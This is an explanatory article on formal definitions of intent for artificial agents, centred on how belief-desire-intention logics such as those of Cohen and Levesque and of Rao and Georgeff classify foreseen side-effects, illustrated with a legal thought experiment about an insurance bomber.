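# Formal definitions of intent for artificial agents: foreseen side-effects, knowing action and primitive intention

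## What a definition of intent has to decide

Intent, or intention, is the aim with which someone acts. Courts use it to distinguish murder from lesser killings, moral philosophers use it to judge how far someone is to blame, and computer scientists have tried since the 1980s to define it precisely enough to use in programs. A formal definition of intent uses an agent's beliefs, values and available actions to separate the results of its action that the agent intended from those it did not. Several such definitions exist for artificial agents, and they differ mostly in how they classify results that the agent foresaw but did not want.

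An example from English criminal law illustrates the disagreement. Someone places a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Does he intend their deaths? The Law Commission, the public body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, includes the example in its report *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015). The example goes back to a 1990 note by the criminal lawyer J C Smith.

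The Law Commission does not say what the insurance covers, and the answer depends partly on that. If the bomber had insured a passenger's life, he would need the passenger to die to collect the money. Suppose instead that the policy covers only the aircraft, so the insurer would pay for the wreck even if everyone on board survived. Then there are reasons for either answer, because the bomber knowingly blows up an aircraft full of people, but killing them is no part of what he set out to do.

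### Three senses of intention

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for three things. One is a plan for the future, as when the bomber intends on Monday to plant the bomb on Friday, though he has yet to buy a detonator. Another is the aim with which someone acts, as when he carries a bag through the airport on Friday with the intention of collecting on the policy. The third is doing something intentionally, which means roughly on purpose. This division follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) with the same one. She found it implausible that the word is simply ambiguous, and philosophers since have tried to explain how the three are related. A formal definition need not explain that, provided it is clear which of the three it defines.

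In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) argued that intentions about the future are states of mind distinct from desires and beliefs. His evidence is that they are held to a stricter standard than desires. Someone who knows there is time today to play basketball or finish a paper, but not both, can rationally want to do both but cannot rationally intend to do both. The standard is stricter because people settle on plans to coordinate what they do later, and a plan that cannot succeed as a whole cannot serve that purpose.

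Artificial intelligence researchers adopted this sense in the 1980s. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) recounts how Bratman's influence eventually led to belief-desire-intention (BDI) frameworks, a family of logics and agent programs that represent the three attitudes separately. Bridewell warns that "belief", "desire" and "intention" mean much less in these frameworks than in everyday talk about people.

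For the bomber on Friday, the question is what aim he acts with. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say explicitly that their definition, written for machine-learning systems, formalises this kind of intention, which they distinguish from both plans for the future and intentional action. From here on, "intention" without qualification means the aim with which an agent acts.

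Intentional action is the hardest to define, because it seems possible to do a thing intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts a case from Anscombe in which a man's job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because he is paid to. According to the entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to harm them.

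Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, even where there are no side-effects. He imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and tries in each to steer a missile into a target. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the player knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. He hits the first target by skill, in just the way he was trying to, so he surely hits it intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, then he intended to hit the second target too, since he was trying just as hard at that game. But it is irrational to hold two intentions that one knows to be incompatible, and it was perfectly sensible for him to try both games. Bratman therefore rejects the requirement and concludes that to do something intentionally a person must intend something, though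 not necessarily that very thing.

He thinks this has the further benefit of letting our interest in holding people responsible shape which actions we class as intentional, while our account of what was in their minds stays accurate. We could then say that the bomber kills the passengers intentionally, and blame him for it, without claiming that their deaths were part of his plan. Other philosophers reply that nobody brings about a mere side-effect intentionally, and the dispute is still open.

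People also consider skill when they judge whether someone acted intentionally. Bridewell describes experiments in which Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people see the ability to carry out an intention reliably as an important part of acting intentionally. A first-time darts player who aims for the bullseye, hits it once and then misses widely looks lucky. He may not have hit it intentionally, even though he was aiming at it.

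### Ends, means and side-effects

An end is an outcome the agent acts to achieve and values for its own sake. A means is an outcome the agent brings about because it leads to an end. A side-effect is a result of the action that is neither an end nor a means. The bomber's end is the money (or whatever he wants it for, which makes no difference here). The explosion and the wreck of the aircraft are means, and the deaths are a side-effect.

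Lawyers say that a person directly intends both their ends and their means. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 English case in which a defendant bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official despite his good motive, because corrupting the mayor was his means of exposing him.

Writers in Bratman's tradition usually illustrate side-effects with a patient at the dentist. She intends to have a tooth filled and goes even though she is sure it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, used this example to test their formal version of Bratman's theory. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, call it a classic and suggest that the patient may have had no anaesthetic because she does not know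 about them or because they do little for her.

The pain of a filling is a side-effect because it contributes nothing to the patient's purpose, not because she dislikes it. A painless filling would serve that purpose just as well. Similarly, the bomber would collect his money just as surely if the passengers lived. Ashton draws a different lesson from the same surgery, that an agent can intend things it dislikes. Hardly anyone desires to have a tooth pulled, but the patient intends it because it is the purpose of the visit.

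Some philosophers doubt that intended effects can be separated so easily from foreseen ones. The bomber thought about the passengers, weighed their deaths against the money, and went ahead. Rozeboom notes that it seems clear that a fully rational person can foresee an important side-effect without intending it. But it also seems plausible that a fully rational person who weighs such a side-effect while deciding thereby decides to bring it about. Rozeboom argues that if we add one more plausible claim about how deliberation works, it becomes impossible for her to foresee an important side-effect without intending it. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, also finds such cases puzzling enough to call for a change in the theory. He proposes that intention relates an agent to both an action and an alternative, so that one always intends to do one thing rather than another. There is therefore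 some philosophical reason, and not just legal convenience, for a definition that counts foreseen side-effects as intended, even if the case of the dentist's patient makes it look wrong.

### The main answers

The formal literature contains four answers. On the broadest, agents intend the side-effects they foresee as well as their ends and means, so the bomber intends the deaths. This is roughly the legal notion of oblique intent, which in some cases is enough for murder. The term comes from Jeremy Bentham's distinction between "direct" and "oblique" intention.

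Another answer defines intending an outcome as knowingly bringing it about, whatever the agent's aim. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, has a similar category. As Ashton quotes it, a person acts "knowingly" when aware that the result is practically certain. The Code ranks this below acting with the purpose of causing the result, whereas this definition makes knowledge the only test of intent.

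Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a primitive attitude, on a par with belief and goal and not reducible to them. On their account, the bomber intends the deaths only if he has an intention to kill, and his payoffs do not determine whether he has one.

The last answer is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted without the prospect of that outcome. The bomber would stay at home if he didn't expect the money, but he would plant the bomb just as readily if the passengers were sure to survive, so he intends to get the money and does not intend the deaths. Ward and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the outcome is guaranteed. If the bomber were going to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be at least as good for him as planting the bomb.

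### Why the choice matters

In law, the choice can separate murder from manslaughter. An algorithm is not a legal person and commits no crimes, but Ashton gives two reasons to care what it intends. Its makers would like to show that it never intends harm, and a prosecutor might use its intent as evidence of what its owner intended. An owner who deliberately uses an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as someone who uses any other tool. The hard case is an algorithm that learned the harmful behaviour by itself. Ashton expects such harm to arise more often as a side-effect than as an aim, because these systems pursue a single objective and have little common sense. If he is right, then under a definition limited to ends and means, the algorithm will not count as having intended the harm in most of the cases that reach a court.

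A definition of intent used to assign blame can also be too broad. Ward and colleagues take an example from Ashton in which a robotic surgeon removes brain tumours. One patient will certainly die without the operation and will probably die with it. The robot operates, and the patient dies. If everything an agent expects counted as intended, the robot would have intended the death of a patient it was trying to save. Any definition that counts more than ends and means as intended needs a way to exclude the surgeon's case while still including the bomber's.

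The same problem affects deception and manipulation, which are usually defined in terms of intent. On the traditional account, lying is speaking with the intention to deceive. Ward and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers have tended to avoid the problem. One group defined lying for language models without mentioning intent, on the grounds that nobody had clearly defined intent for such models. Another described a manipulative system as one that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", which leaves the meaning of "as if" unclear.

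A chatbot that gives a true answer, predicting that some readers will misunderstand it, deceives those readers if foreseen effects count as intended. If only ends and means count, it deceives them only when their misunderstanding serves one of its goals. The same question arises for a system that recommends videos and makes some of its viewers compulsive. If the system keeps them watching by making them compulsive, the compulsion is a means, and the system intends it even on a narrow definition. If the compulsion is a side-effect of recommending videos that people would have watched anyway, whether the system intends it depends on how the definition treats side-effects.

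### Possible worlds, causal models and expected utility

Logicians often describe an attitude by a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. For example, an agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every world that could be the actual one as far as the agent can tell. Rao and Georgeff treat intention similarly. In their account, an agent intends a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent has committed to trying to bring about.

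This simple definition has an awkward consequence. Call the set of worlds that fit the bomber's intentions I, and suppose for now that I contains only worlds he thinks possible. He intends to blow up the aircraft, so it blows up in every world in I. In every world he thinks possible, if the aircraft blows up, the passengers die. So the passengers die in every world in I, and by the definition he intends their deaths. In general, if p is true in every world in I, and q is true in every world in I where p is true, then q is true in every world in I. An attitude with this property is called closed, meaning that whoever holds it towards one thing also holds it towards whatever follows. The same argument applies to the dentist's patient, who by this definition intends the pain.

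This is acceptable for belief because the logic describes a perfect reasoner, who would not miss consequences of their beliefs as real people do. Khaitovich and Özgün stress that this justification fails for intention. A patient who reasoned perfectly would clearly foresee the pain and still not intend it. Closure comes in several strengths, depending on the sense of "follows", and much of the logical work on intention consists of attempts to block the unwanted forms. One approach is to let I include worlds that the agent thinks impossible, such as a world with a painless filling. Another is to require more than truth in every world in I for a statement to count as intended.

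A structural causal model describes the same situation with variables and with equations that say how each depends on others. Let P be 1 if the bomber plants the bomb and 0 if he does not. Let W be 1 if the device works and 0 if it fails, which is a matter of chance. The explosion E, the money M and the deaths D then have one equation each:

E = P × W
M = E
D = E

Fixing a variable from outside means replacing its equation with a value and leaving the other equations alone. This changes only what depends on the variable, not its causes. If D is fixed at 0, the passengers live, but the aircraft still explodes and the insurer still pays. Finding out that D is 0 is different, because someone who learned that the passengers were alive would infer that the bomb had not gone off and that the insurer would not pay.

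The difference matters for side-effects. If the set I contains only worlds the bomber thinks possible, the explosion, the payout and the deaths are true in all of them, so the set gives no basis for treating them differently. The model's equations do distinguish the explosion as a means from the deaths as a side-effect, because the payout depends on the explosion but not on the deaths, which are on a separate branch.

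The remaining tool is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

### The bomber in numbers

Suppose the payout is worth 100 to the bomber, planting the bomb is worth -0.5, the passengers' deaths are worth -5, and doing nothing is worth 0. He minds the deaths, but not much, since he would give up only a twentieth of the payout to have the passengers live.

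In the certain version the bomb always works, so planting it is worth 100 - 0.5 - 5 = 94.5. In the long-shot version it works 1% of the time. If it works he again gets 94.5, and if it fails he loses 0.5, so the expected utility is 0.01 × 94.5 + 0.99 × (-0.5) = 0.45.

| | Chance that the bomb works | Utility if it works | Utility if it fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain version | 100% | 94.5 | does not arise | 94.5 |
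| Long-shot version | 1% | 94.5 | -0.5 | 0.45 |
| Doing nothing | no bomb | no bomb | no bomb | 0 |

Even when the bomb is unlikely to explode, planting it is slightly better for him than doing nothing, so he plants it in both versions. The bomb in the Law Commission's own example has a 50% chance of exploding, which would be worth 47 on these numbers.

The bomber wants the same thing in each version, but what he knows differs. When the bomb always works, he knows that planting it will kill the passengers. In the long-shot version, he thinks planting it will almost certainly kill nobody, but he still knows that if he gets his money, the passengers will be dead. The Law Commission made its bomb unreliable to show the difference between a result that is certain to follow from the act and one that is certain to follow if the act succeeds. Definitions that rely on foresight have to choose between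 the two.

In the long-shot version, the bomber will probably never see the insurance money, yet he is obviously after it. Ashton makes the point with an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits. The assassin intended to shoot his victim, and if the odds excused him, anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. A definition that requires the agent to be confident of a result would imply that the long-shot bomber doesn't intend the deaths, but also that he doesn't intend to collect the insurance.

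## Cohen and Levesque: intention as a goal the agent persists in

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed that an intention is a kind of goal that the agent persists in. They took belief, goal and time as basic and built intention from them in four steps, whereas Rao and Georgeff gave intention its own operator. Cohen and Levesque offered their account as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action.

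### What the theory had to reproduce

The requirements came from Bratman, who held that intentions about the future have particular functions in planning. They set problems for the agent to solve. If the bomber decides on Monday to bomb the aircraft on Friday, he has to work out where to get a detonator. They also rule out later intentions that conflict with them, so he will not also plan to be abroad on Friday. Finally, they lead people to track their progress and try again when they fail. If one shop refuses to sell the bomber the parts, he goes to another.

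A survey page from 1994, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists four further requirements. Agents believe their intentions are possible, do not believe they will fail to carry them out, and in some circumstances believe they will succeed. They also need not intend all the side-effects they expect.

### The definitions

In this theory, a possible world is a single course of events, with one past and one future. An agent chooses some of the worlds it thinks possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds. The bomber thinks it possible that he will plant the bomb on Friday and possible that he will stay at home. In every world he chooses, he plants the bomb and the insurer pays him, so being paid is one of his goals.

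Since an agent can choose only from worlds it thinks possible, it cannot have a goal it believes is impossible. But everything the agent believes is also one of its goals, because whatever is true in every world it thinks possible is true in the worlds it chooses. If the bomber believes that Paris is in France, then one of his goals is that Paris is in France.

The next two steps narrow this down. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis on the theory, sets out the definitions in full. With the symbol for the agent left out, they begin:

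LATER p = ¬p ∧ ◇p

A-GOAL p = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p)

P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

Here ¬ means "not", ◇ means "now or at some later time", and □ means "now and always". BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever comes true, q has come true by then. An achievement goal (A-GOAL) is something that the agent believes is false now and that is true later in all the agent's chosen worlds. A persistent goal (P-GOAL) is an achievement goal that the agent does not drop until it believes either that the goal has come true or that it never will.

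The last step defines intention as a persistent goal with a particular kind of content. There is one definition for intending an action a:

INTEND₁ a = P-GOAL DONE((BEL(HAPPENS a))?; a)

The semicolon means "and then", and the question mark marks a test that a statement is true at that moment. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having just done it after believing that it was about to do it. If the bomber absent-mindedly leaves the wrong bag on board and it happens to contain the bomb, he has not carried out his intention to plant it.

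Intending a state of affairs p needs a longer definition, since an agent may intend a result before it knows how to bring it about:

INTEND₂ p = P-GOAL ∃e DONE([BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(e; p?))]?; e; p?)

The agent is committed to having done some sequence e of its own actions that ended with p. Just before starting, it must have believed that it was about to do some sequence e′ of its own actions that would end with p, though it need not have known exactly which. In at least one of its chosen worlds, e must also happen and end with p. This last condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose the bomber trips on the way to his seat, the bomb goes off early, and the blast wrecks the aircraft. He has the wreck he wanted, but he trips in none of his chosen worlds, so he has not carried out his intention.

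### Whether the bomber intends the deaths

In the certain version, the bomb always works, and the aircraft explodes in every world the bomber has chosen. Goals defined this way are closed under belief, so the passengers' deaths are also a goal of his. Because he knows the passengers are alive now, their deaths are an achievement goal too. So far, the deaths have the same status as the explosion.

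The difference appears at the third step. A goal the agent has only because of some belief can disappear with that belief. Suppose the bomber hears on Wednesday that the airline may fly the aircraft empty. He still means to blow it up, but some of his chosen worlds now contain an explosion and no deaths. The deaths are no longer a goal of his, although he does not think that they have happened or that they never will. They were not a persistent goal, so he did not intend them. Likewise, the dentist's patient does not intend her pain if she learns of an anaesthetic that might work.

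But if the bomber can never give up the belief that the explosion will kill the passengers, their deaths remain a goal for as long as the explosion does. When he believes that the aircraft has exploded, he also believes that they are dead. He has therefore kept the goal until he thought it was achieved, which makes it persistent. The goal also meets the extra conditions for intending a state of affairs, because he expects his own act to kill the passengers and has chosen worlds in which it does, so on this definition he intends to kill them.

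Creel lists the general inference as invalid. An agent can have a persistent goal p and always believe that p brings q with it, yet not have q as a persistent goal. The definitions allow this in two cases: when q is already true, and so cannot be an achievement goal, and when the agent gives up p as impossible but still thinks q possible. For example, if the police find the bomb on Thursday night, the bomber abandons the explosion and the deaths cease to be a goal, although he may think the passengers could still die in an ordinary crash. Neither case applies to a bomber whose plan goes ahead.

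The deaths can be a persistent goal even if the bomber *could* give up the belief, because each world has only one future and persistence depends on what happens in it. If he hears nothing to change his mind before Friday, the goal persists. Two bombers could therefore have the same plans, beliefs and values on Monday, yet only one of them would intend to kill, because the other will read a notice from the airline on Wednesday. This is hard to accept if intention is part of an agent's present state of mind. Creel notices a related oddity, that agents can be mistaken about their own commitments because they need not be aware of the persistence condition.

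In their companion chapter *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) claim only that agents can avoid intending *all* the side-effects they foresee. According to Creel, they admit that their solution is imperfect.

In the long-shot version, the bomber thinks the bomb is unlikely to work. He can still have the explosion as a persistent goal, because he may choose worlds he thinks unlikely. But to intend the explosion, he must choose worlds in which he believes, just before acting, that his act will end in an explosion. He expects not to believe this, so he considers those worlds impossible and cannot choose them. He therefore intends neither the deaths nor the explosion. Ashton's assassin, who expects to miss, is a counterexample to any definition with this result.

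### The Little Nell problem

Persistence better handles an older puzzle about agents that trust their own plans. The computer scientist Drew McDermott posed it in 1982, and Thomason (2016) presented it to philosophers in *The Little Nell Problem*. Little Nell is tied to railway tracks, and a train is coming. Dudley Doright thinks he has time to save her and forms the intention to do so. He is confident of achieving what he intends, so he now believes that Nell will be saved. When he then reviews his plans, he sees no point in intending something that is going to happen anyway. He drops the intention, and the train kills her.

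Both principles Dudley relies on seem sensible. People can plan around their intentions only if they believe they will carry them out. Someone who intends to spend August in London can plan to see a play there only because he expects to be in London. It is also reasonable to drop an intention that has become unnecessary. In Thomason's example, Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend but gives up the idea when a friend says she will bring some.

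If Nell's rescue is a persistent goal for Dudley, he cannot make his mistake. He may drop it only when he believes that she is safe *now* or that she never will be. Believing that she will be safe later does not meet either condition, so he keeps the goal and sets off for the tracks.

Alex also cannot change his mind. He has not bought the beer and still can, so he has to go to the shop. Thomason lists seven good grounds for abandoning an intention, among them a better opportunity and the loss of the original reason, and says that Cohen and Levesque allow only two. He thinks this much persistence may suit a robot that gets its goals as commands, but not an agent that forms its own goals.

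The definition has stranger consequences for the bomber. Suppose the insurer pays him by mistake on Thursday, and he therefore stays at home on Friday. He has dropped the goal of causing the explosion without believing it achieved or impossible, so it was never a persistent goal. By the definition, he did not intend the explosion even on Monday, when he was looking for a detonator.

Cohen and Levesque can partly reply to this, because they also allow intentions relative to other beliefs and goals. They use these for a preliminary account of commitments between people, in which one person's intention depends on beliefs about another's. Alex might intend to buy beer relative to the belief that nobody else will bring any, and he could then drop the intention if he lost that belief. The bomber might intend the explosion relative to his goal of getting the money. Thomason suspects that a thorough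 attempt to cover the remaining grounds would produce a very different theory.

His own solution is that an agent should abandon an intention if it believes the goal would come about even if it acted on no plan to achieve it. Alex can stay at home because his friend would still bring the beer, but Dudley has to act because Nell would die without him. The rule has to cover every plan for the goal, not just the one the agent has adopted. Dudley might have two equally good routes to the tracks. If he did not take the first, he would take the second and still save Nell, but that is no reason to give up on saving her.

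McDermott had considered a rule of this kind and did not see how to make it work. Thomason argues that applying it need not be much harder than ordinary planning. Before he heard about Nell, Dudley meant to have breakfast and read a novel, so he only has to ask what would happen to her if he did so.

### Singh's objections

The computer scientist Munindar Singh published the best-known critique of the theory in 1992. He first criticizes a theorem linking persistent goals to what actually happens. Cohen and Levesque assume that agents eventually drop every goal. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal p and does not come to believe p is impossible before dropping the goal. The agent may drop the goal only if it believes p is achieved or impossible, so when it does, it must believe p is achieved. If the agent is also never wrong when it believes p, then p is true.

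This argument doesn't require the agent to do anything. Singh supposes he has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. He can keep this goal, never conclude that it is impossible, and always be right when he believes Kohl is there. It follows that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them tries to get him there.

Creel blames the assumption that goals do not last forever, which rules out endless pursuit but not endless procrastination. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, replace it with the assumption that a committed agent will eventually adopt a definite plan and act on it, unless it comes to think the goal impossible. The agent then succeeds only if it is right that the plan will work.

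Singh also shows that, under this definition, an agent cannot intend to repeat what it has just done. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes false, and a lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes he has done so. Creel and colleagues answer that people do not intend actions for their own sake. The lumberjack intends each stroke to produce a deeper cut than the last, so the second stroke has an intended outcome that is not yet true.

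The remaining objection concerns agents with more than one intention. A cafeteria worker has one order for coffee and another for tea. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, since that depends on which is ready and which pot he can reach. To fulfil an intention to carry out the whole sequence for coffee, he must have believed before starting that he was about to do all of it. He believed this about neither drink, so he has not fulfilled his intention, whichever one he serves.

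Creel points out that the worker could still be committed to serving each drink later, with the right belief beforehand. But he agrees that the example calls for a weaker sense of intention, in which an agent is committed to bringing something about but has not settled how. He defines a weak intention towards p as a persistent goal of having done something that ended with p. A strong intention adds the belief that a particular sequence, which the agent is about to carry out, will end with p. The cafeteria worker weakly intends to serve both drinks.

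The weaker sense also handles the long-shot bomber better, since he weakly intends the explosion even though he doubts it will happen. However, it does not distinguish the explosion from the deaths as long as he keeps believing that the explosion would cause them. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the side-effect problem remains in their revised theory.

These repairs further complicate an already complicated theory. Its definition of intending a state of affairs already places beliefs and choices inside a statement about past action, which in turn sits inside a persistent goal with its own conditions. Creel concedes that persistent goals can be unwieldy, but defends the approach for using few basic attitudes, since each additional one complicates the logic. According to Creel and colleagues, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin's simpler 2004 version is a propositional logic that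 defines intention without mentioning actions.

### Causes and values

The definitions lack any notion of cause, and simplifying them would not add one. Creel notes that the semantics contain no causal links between actions and results, only courses of events in which some things are true after others. Suppose the bomber expects to finish his coffee on Friday just as the sun comes up. He believes that the sun has not risen yet, that it will, and that he is about to do something after which it will be up. He will go on expecting the sunrise until he sees it. These conditions satisfy every clause in the definition of intending a state of affairs, so by that definition he intends the sunrise.

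The theory also has no utilities, and an agent's chosen worlds are given rather than derived from its payoffs. The bomber's payoffs therefore don't determine what he intends unless someone also specifies which worlds he has chosen.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use causal models and utilities to test whether the agent would still have acted if its action had made no difference to the outcome. The bomber would have drunk his coffee whether or not it affected the sunrise, so by this test he does not intend the sunrise.

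### What later logics kept

The theory had practical uses despite these faults. Creel mentions Nicholas Jennings's industrial robotics application and STEAM, Milind Tambe's architecture for teams of agents. Both draw on a theory of joint intention that grew out of Cohen and Levesque's work. He also stresses that their theory was a specification for designers rather than a logic for agents to reason with, so it could be useful without describing human intentions correctly.

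In 2007 Creel and colleagues still called Cohen and Levesque's work the standard reference on BDI logics. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, say that it set the pattern for much later research, which studied intention as a commitment related to beliefs, desires and goals. Later logics often kept the idea of commitment without the four-step definition. Rao and Georgeff, for instance, took intentions as basic and described several policies for keeping or dropping them. Van Zee and colleagues represent an intention as an action paired with a time, stored in a database next to the agent's beliefs. The intentions and beliefs are coherent if the agent can believe it possible to carry out all its intended actions together.

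They give the intention a time because persistence alone does not make a robot useful. One version of their imaginary household robot, Bobby, no longer drops its tasks but puts them off until the last moment. Sent to buy food for a dinner party, it waits until just before the shop closes, gets held up at an open bridge, and comes home with nothing. Bobby could have had a persistent goal of buying the food all afternoon, because a persistent goal has no deadline.

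## Rao and Georgeff: intention as a primitive attitude

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent avoids intending a side-effect only if it stops expecting that side-effect at some point. Rao and Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, wanted to let an agent expect a side-effect firmly and permanently without intending it. They therefore gave intention its own set of possible worlds instead of defining it in terms of belief, goal and time.

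Rao and Georgeff treat intention as primitive, meaning that their logic doesn't define it in terms of anything else and restricts it only through axioms. The axioms connect an agent's intentions with its beliefs, goals and actions, but they don't fully determine what the agent intends, so whoever uses the logic has to supply the intentions.

### Three sets of worlds

A possible world in this logic is a tree with one past and many futures. On Friday morning, the bomber's tree has a branch on which he plants the bomb and another on which he stays at home. If he is unsure of something, such as whether the flight is full, he has several trees, one for each possibility.

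Two operators describe the branches of a tree. "Optional ψ" means that ψ is true on at least one branch from the present, and "inevitable ψ" means that it is true on all of them. The symbol ◇ means "now or at some later time", so optional ◇p means that p can come about, and inevitable ◇p means that it will.

At each moment, the agent has a set of belief worlds, a set of goal worlds and a set of intention worlds. The belief worlds are those it thinks possible. Rao and Georgeff use "goals" for chosen desires that do not conflict and that the agent believes it can achieve. The intention worlds are those it has committed to trying to realise. BEL(p), GOAL(p) and INTEND(p) mean that p is true in every world of the corresponding set.

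An agent forms goals from its beliefs, and intentions from its goals, by removing branches from its trees. Rao and Georgeff (2013) illustrate this in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first presented in 1991, with a politician called Phil who believes he could stand for the House of Representatives again, run for the Senate, or retire. He does not seriously consider retiring, so his goal worlds leave out that branch. Once he has decided between the House and the Senate, his intention worlds contain only the branches that fit his decision.

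A tree with some branches cut off and nothing else changed is a sub-world of the original. The main constraint in the 1991 logic, which Rao and Georgeff call strong realism, is that every belief world has a sub-world among the goal worlds and every goal world has a sub-world among the intention worlds. This supports two axioms, which apply to statements α about what is optional:

INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)
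GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

If the bomber intends to have some option, then, it is also one of his goals, and he believes it is open to him.

Another axiom, INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), links intention to behaviour. If an agent intends to perform a single basic action now, it will attempt it, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the environment. The converse does not hold, so agents can do things they do not intend. Other axioms require agents to believe they have whatever goals and intentions they have, and to notice which basic actions have taken place.

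The last axiom requires agents to give up every intention eventually, so that they do not put things off for ever. It cannot be right as stated, because logical truths hold in every world and every agent in this logic therefore always intends them. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the axiom to statements about actions, but for a different reason, which is that some goals, such as keeping a machine running, have no natural end.

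### A bomber who does not intend the deaths

Strong realism requires each belief world to have a counterpart among the intention worlds, but it also allows intention worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible. Rao and Georgeff's proof that agents need not intend side-effects depends on these extra worlds.

The certain version of the bombing needs just three worlds:

| World | Belongs to | What happens on its branches |
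|---|---|---|
| b | beliefs | He plants the bomb, the aircraft explodes, the passengers die and the insurer pays; or he stays at home and nothing happens |
| w₁ | goals and intentions | He plants the bomb, the aircraft explodes, the passengers die and the insurer pays |
| w₂ | goals and intentions | He plants the bomb, the aircraft explodes, the passengers survive and the insurer pays |

The model satisfies strong realism. Removing the stay-at-home branch from b gives w₁, so the belief world b has a sub-world among the goal worlds. The goal worlds and the intention worlds are the same, and every world counts as a sub-world of itself, so each goal world has a sub-world among the intention worlds.

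The aircraft explodes and the insurer pays in both w₁ and w₂, so the bomber intends the explosion and the money. He is certain that an explosion will kill the passengers, because in b there is no explosion without deaths. But the passengers survive in w₂, so he does not intend their deaths. This remains true even if he never stops believing that an explosion would kill them.

He can still take the deaths into account when he plans. Rao and Georgeff point out that the dentist's patient, who is certain of the pain but does not intend it, can use that belief to decide to bring a strong painkiller.

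However, the axioms do not require w₂. If we delete it, the remaining model still satisfies them, but the bomber now intends to kill, even though his beliefs and behaviour are unchanged. The logic therefore proves that someone could bomb the aircraft without intending the deaths, but it does not determine whether this bomber intends them.

### What an intention still brings with it

Believing that p leads to q does not commit an agent who intends p to intending q. But intending that p leads to q does:

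INTEND(p) ∧ INTEND(p → q) → INTEND(q)

Agents also intend everything that follows logically from what they intend. Suppose the bomber intends to blow up a full aircraft. The aircraft that explodes is full in all his intention worlds, so he intends it to be full, although he would be paid the same for an empty one.

The result therefore depends on whether a modeller treats the link between explosions and deaths as something the bomber believes or as a law of the model. If it is only a belief, w₂ is allowed, but a law holds in every world, so it rules out w₂ and he intends the deaths. Rao and Georgeff say that a weaker semantics would partly solve the problem, but they keep the standard one. Later logicians have tried to remove this kind of closure as well.

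The agent also ends up intending the side-effects again if its intentions are calculated from payoffs. Rao and Georgeff show how to do this calculation in the paper about Phil. They start with a decision tree of the agent's choices, the chance events, and the value of each outcome. They make a separate world for each way the chance events could turn out, then keep only the branches that the agent's decision rule picks as best. The resulting worlds are the agent's intention worlds. Since each one is a belief world with branches removed, no world like w₂ can appear among them.

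In the version without uncertainty, the bomber has a single belief world, where planting the bomb is worth 94.5 and staying at home is worth 0, so he keeps the planting branch. The explosion, the payout and the deaths are all on that branch, so he intends all three.

The long-shot version has two belief worlds, one with a probability of 1% in which the bomb works and one in which it fails. Planting the bomb has an expected utility of 0.45, so he keeps the planting branch in both. He therefore intends to plant the bomb, but he does not intend to destroy the aircraft or collect the insurance, because these happen in only one of the two worlds. This is wrong for the same reason as in the case of Ashton's assassin. Rao and Georgeff say that their paper's conditions are very strong and that relaxing them would solve some of these problems. But relaxing them means admitting worlds that the payoffs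 did not produce.

### Realism and the asymmetry thesis

Bratman held that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but that one can rationally intend it without believing that one will. For example, someone can intend to stop at the bookshop on the way home and still suspect that he will forget. Logicians have extended this asymmetry thesis from intention and belief to every pairing of belief, desire and intention. Some of the resulting principles forbid conflicts between two attitudes, and others allow an agent to have one without the other.

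Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, lists nine such principles and compares three ways of connecting the attitudes. Her versions of the axioms leave out time, so "BEL(p)" here means roughly that the agent believes p is achievable.

| | Axioms | Must the agent intend the side-effects it foresees? | Principles satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | BEL(p) → GOAL(p); GOAL(p) → INTEND(p) | Yes | 6 of 9 |
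| Strong realism | INTEND(p) → GOAL(p); GOAL(p) → BEL(p) | No | 6 of 9 |
| Weak realism | INTEND(p) → ¬GOAL(¬p); INTEND(p) → ¬BEL(¬p); GOAL(p) → ¬BEL(¬p) | No | 9 of 9 |

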